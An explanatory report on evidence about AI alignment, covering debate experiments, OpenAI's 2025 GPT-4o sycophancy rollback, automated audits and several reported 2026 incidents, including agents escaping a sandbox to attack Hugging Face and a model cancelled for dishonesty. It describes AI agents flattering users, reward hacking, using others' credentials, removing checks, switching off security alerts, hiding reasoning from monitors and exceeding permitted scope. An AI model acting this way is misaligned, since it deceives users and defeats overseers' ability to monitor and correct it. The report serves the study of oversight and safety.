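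Training both sides is expensive and hard to balance, so it would help to know whether the critic needs training at all. Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 without training any models. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The researchers then simulated stronger players by selecting the solutions, critiques and replies that did best with a weaker judge. This took over 50,000 model calls per problem and cost about $500.

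On programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy when there was no critic and raised it when there was one. Selecting the most effective critiques instead of using an ordinary one made no measurable difference to accuracy. A reply from the proposer helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

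If this result held in training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid most of the trouble that Bob caused. DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest otherwise, since debate with fixed critics did no better than the judge alone. The results may differ because selection applies less pressure than reinforcement learning. Selection can only find solutions that the model was already fairly likely to write, while reinforcement learning can lead the model step by step to tricks it would almost never have tried, such as writing in the judge's voice. A fixed critic might handle ordinary mistakes well but fail against tricks developed to get past it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation, and also that the problems it used may have been too easy to show the value of a better critic.

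### Tasks whose answers people already know

Every debate in these experiments was about a task with a checkable answer, because the researchers needed to tell whether debate had worked. With such a task, a developer could instead reward the model based on whether its answer is correct, without using a judge, and this gave the best result on DeepMind's problems. Debate would be most useful for tasks that have no answer to check against, such as writing research plans.

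Kenton and colleagues expect those tasks to be harder for the judge. A judge can often confirm a false step in a calculation once a critic has found it. But an objection to a research plan may be reasonable without being decisive, so the judge has to rely more on how convincing the two sides sound. On the other hand, DeepMind's judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct. Even after Bob exposed a flaw in Alice's reasoning, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem to find out whether her answer happened to be right. A critic could be more useful in a task that rewarded sound reasoning.

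The judges were all AI systems, and DeepMind's judge had an architecture and training data similar to the policy's. This setup resembles a developer using last year's model to train this year's, but it provides little evidence of how well a person would judge. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models with a small judge and treating a more capable judge's verdict as the truth. This would reveal tricks that fool only the small judge, but not those that fool both.

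## What deployed systems show

Researchers who test debate choose problems with known answers, but people bring all kinds of requests to a released model, and it fails in some ways that nobody thought to test for. The record of deployed systems is harder to interpret than an experiment, because developers change several things at once and publish only part of what they find. But OpenAI itself partly blamed human feedback for problems with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

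### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

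A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores corrections 0.4 higher than agreement with a false belief, while users' clicks favour agreement by 0.6. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, corrections still score 0.2 higher. If clicks make up 50%, agreement scores 0.1 higher, and strong optimisation can turn that small difference into a large change in behaviour. A developer could therefore add a useful signal, see no harm at first, and later make agreement score higher through another change that weakens the primary reward.

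OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

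OpenAI went by the favourable figures despite the unease of a few experts. After two days of watching how people used the new version and what they said about it, the company could see that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

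Critics can argue that human feedback caused the fault, because users' clicks helped to train the model and users' reactions in the trial helped to approve it. A preference for agreeable answers could distort both the training and the approval. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The button records only a user's first reaction, so it misses cases where someone may enjoy hearing that they should quit their job and regret it a month later.

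Averages can hide this kind of harm. Suppose an update makes answers slightly more pleasant for 99 users in 100, but the answers persuade the other user to make a rash decision. The approval rate would probably rise, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so one in 100 would be 5 million people.

Supporters can reply that human feedback exposed the fault. Experts noticed that something was wrong even though the fixed tests looked good, and user feedback after the release helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days. People may also have contributed to the primary reward signal that had restrained sycophancy, though OpenAI does not say what that signal contains.

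Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different kinds of feedback. A click records whether someone liked an answer. An expert who spends hours with a model, or a user who writes a complaint, can describe a pattern across many answers. OpenAI's remedies give this second kind more weight. The company added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to block a launch over problems such as deception, even when user trials look good. It also planned an early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

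The episode is limited evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no comparison with the same update trained without the clicks. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The quick discovery is only mildly reassuring, since flattery is easy to recognise. Users would have been much slower to notice a model that gave convincing wrong answers to questions they couldn't check.

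### Better results in automated audits

The most favourable evidence comes from Anthropic's models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes how the company audits them. An AI agent tries to make the model misbehave in a given scenario, such as one where the model works as a shopping assistant on the dark web. A separate AI judge then evaluates the transcript. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available.

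*Alignment is not solved* reports that, by this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released in May. Opus 4.5 did better still in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Fixed tests and users' impressions were consistent with these results. Early versions of Opus 4 had shown record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic dealt with before the release. Blackmail in tests also nearly disappeared starting with Sonnet 4.5.

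Developers found a fault, trained against it, and released a better model, as supporters of iteration would hope. But the fixes relied partly on machine-generated data, and an AI judge measured the result, so the record is stronger evidence for repeated correction than for human comparisons. Anthropic also audited its own models. If a company trains against the kinds of scenario its auditors use, audit scores can improve faster than behaviour in other situations.

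A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic found that one of its training datasets had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests, and removed it. The resulting model recognised tests less often and also behaved better. If its good behaviour had depended on recognising tests, it should have behaved worse. Leike concludes that test recognition had a minor effect on Anthropic's results, and says he can't speak for other companies' models.

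In December 2026 OpenAI reported a related result that surprised its researchers. Models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests could still help rank models, even though they didn't accurately predict how often each would misbehave. But developers will have to keep repeating such checks. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説* describes a chart from OpenAI in which newer and more capable models recognise tests more often.

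OpenAI also uses auditing agents, and gives them a great deal of computing power to look for failures that rarely appear in ordinary use. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, or invented records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Monitoring of real work inside the company revealed a different kind of mistake. A user had told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off. A person can easily see why this was wrong once someone has discovered it.

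Some researchers have become much less worried because of results like Anthropic's. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, and found current models more aligned than he had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says that basic methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected. But he also says that much will start to break down once models far exceed human ability. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, also thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet faced.

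### One model, better and worse

Later models have not improved on every measure. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports these results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| More serious signs of misalignment in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |
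| Changed its written reasoning when told to | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Completed a simulated attack outside the permitted scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first two rows come from OpenAI and the third from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose test involved no real systems. The Institute found that Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning but exceeded them anyway. It exceeded them much less often when researchers told it that anything not on the list was out of scope, so part of the problem was how Astra interpreted ambiguous instructions.

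The second row matters because people and AI monitors read a model's written reasoning to find out what it is doing. The test measured what Astra could do when told to, so it doesn't show that Astra usually hides its reasoning. But when OpenAI told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less of it. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning at all.

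### What developers now train on

Human comparisons are only one of the signals that shape these models. In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it first trains a model on good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers according to whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's Model Spec, and whether users like them. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each signal gets.

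Work at data suppliers suggests that the mix of training methods is changing quickly. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) interviewed Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers including Google DeepMind and Meta. Rane said more than half of Scale's training work now involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Much of this work is building environments where models practise tasks, such as a copy of a banking website that includes almost every step a customer might take.

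That figure describes one vendor's business. It doesn't show how much of the reward comes from people, because reinforcement learning can also take its reward from automatic checks or AI judges. Neither OpenAI's account nor Scale's figure gives the shares of human labels, AI labels and verifiable rewards in a current model.

The shift suggests that people are spending more time designing tasks and less time comparing answers. This changes which mistakes are likely. A model rewarded whenever a ticket appears in the user's account may learn to book tickets well, but it may also learn to ignore the user's budget if the check doesn't cover it. Rane also said that there are fundamental limits to how well this kind of training prepares models for situations they haven't seen. If so, good conduct learned in practice environments may not carry over to new ones either.

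### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* gives figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

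In its technical report, OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test, and discusses reward hacking as a common problem in training and testing. According to a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the company also found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its discussion of what went wrong.

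Training can easily encourage such persistence. If an agent gets no reward for reporting that a task is impossible, and a forbidden shortcut works one time in a hundred, the shortcut has the higher expected reward. A developer can change this by rewarding honest reports of failure or penalising the shortcut, but the penalty works only if someone detects the shortcut.

OpenAI's explanation thus concerns rewards for solving tasks more than raters' preferences. Anyone who had read the messages would have seen that the agents were breaking the rules, but there were too many for people to check easily. At one minute per message, one person would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read them all. According to OpenAI, the automated guardrails it uses in its products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

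OpenAI also missed warnings. In May, agents began using an internal software service to communicate, and in early July they caused it to fail. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. Testing revealed the fault before anyone outside the company was harmed, but people didn't act on it in time, and the damage occurred during a later test.

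In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, unlike the report by METR and Redwood Research. He thinks OpenAI treats the problem as more ordinary than it is. Without the reasoning, outsiders can't use OpenAI's report to check its claim that the agents were only trying to solve the test.

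### A pause and a cancelled release

On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the pause it strengthened its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break through them. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October.

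The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found several more weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

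A separate case ended better, because OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company had planned to release the model in October. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside services when this might be unsafe.

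After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason not to launch a model, and this time it withheld the model. The company hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning. Iteration worked here as its supporters intend, but the case also shows that a newer model can be less aligned than the one before it.

| Case | What OpenAI blamed | When OpenAI caught the fault |
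|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A reward from users' clicks, combined with other changes | Within days of the release |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Reward hacking, and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible | Signs from May onwards, but no effective response before the break-in |
| Escape during training, September 2026 | A configuration error; no training signal named | After the model had reached the internet |
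| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No training signal named | In internal tests before the release |

The GPT-4o case is the only one in which the company blamed what people had said they liked. This doesn't show that human feedback has become safer. If developers now train more on completed tasks than on people's preferences, more of the failures will come from training on tasks, even if human feedback is as flawed as before.

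### Evidence before training continues

OpenAI responded to these incidents in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a safety case, the kind of argument that operators of nuclear power plants have to make, but calls that an aspiration.

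The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting errors, and should have both AI agents and people check the training data. They should also measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which they would stop training. A live monitor should be able to pause a training run and alert a person on call. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once people use the model.

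OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, to address the same danger as Wentworth's argument about hidden problems. If a grader penalised suspicious thoughts, the model could earn more reward by leaving them out of its reasoning while behaving as before, and the monitors would lose a warning sign.

The guidelines describe good practices that could support a safety case, but a developer could follow all of them and still not know how often a model would cause serious harm.

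OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it can't fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Outside assessors may soon provide better evidence about training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to secretly work against their developers, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have tried it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would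 reveal it. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the published reports, but it cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz approves of the four organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged.

The limits on superintelligence that OpenAI proposed on 30 November would also depend on measurement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants to base them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model's perplexity could therefore fail to reflect a large gain in capability. Anthropic has meanwhile delayed the pretraining of new frontier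 models by six weeks, and says the delay is unrelated to any safety incident.

### No comparison group, and failures nobody saw

To find out whether human feedback made GPT-4o safer overall, researchers would need a version trained the same way but without the feedback. Developers have little commercial reason to make one. Comparing generations doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either, because each new model differs from the last in many ways. Leike credits simple interventions for the improvement in Claude, and he may well be right, but the audit scores alone can't separate the effect of those interventions from that of everything else Anthropic changed in the same six months.

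The record also omits failures that nobody detected, which makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose monitors catch 80% of an older model's serious failures but only 40% of a newer model's, because the newer one reveals less in its reasoning. If each model has 100 serious failures, the number of flags falls from 80 to 40, although the newer model is no safer. GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious flags as its predecessor and was also harder to monitor. Its behaviour may have improved, but the developer can't tell from the number of flags without also knowing how many failures the monitors missed.

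Checking a sample of tasks cannot rule out very rare failures, even with a perfect monitor. If a developer checks 54,000 tasks and finds no case of some failure, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 18,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that carries out 10 million tasks a day would fail in this way more than 500 times a day.

Companies that investigate and publish more will appear to have more incidents. OpenAI appears in most of these cases partly because it commissioned outside reports on the break-in and published its own. ITPro notes that Anthropic and Meta admitted to similar incidents afterwards. A developer that has reported nothing may have safer models, or it may have investigated less.
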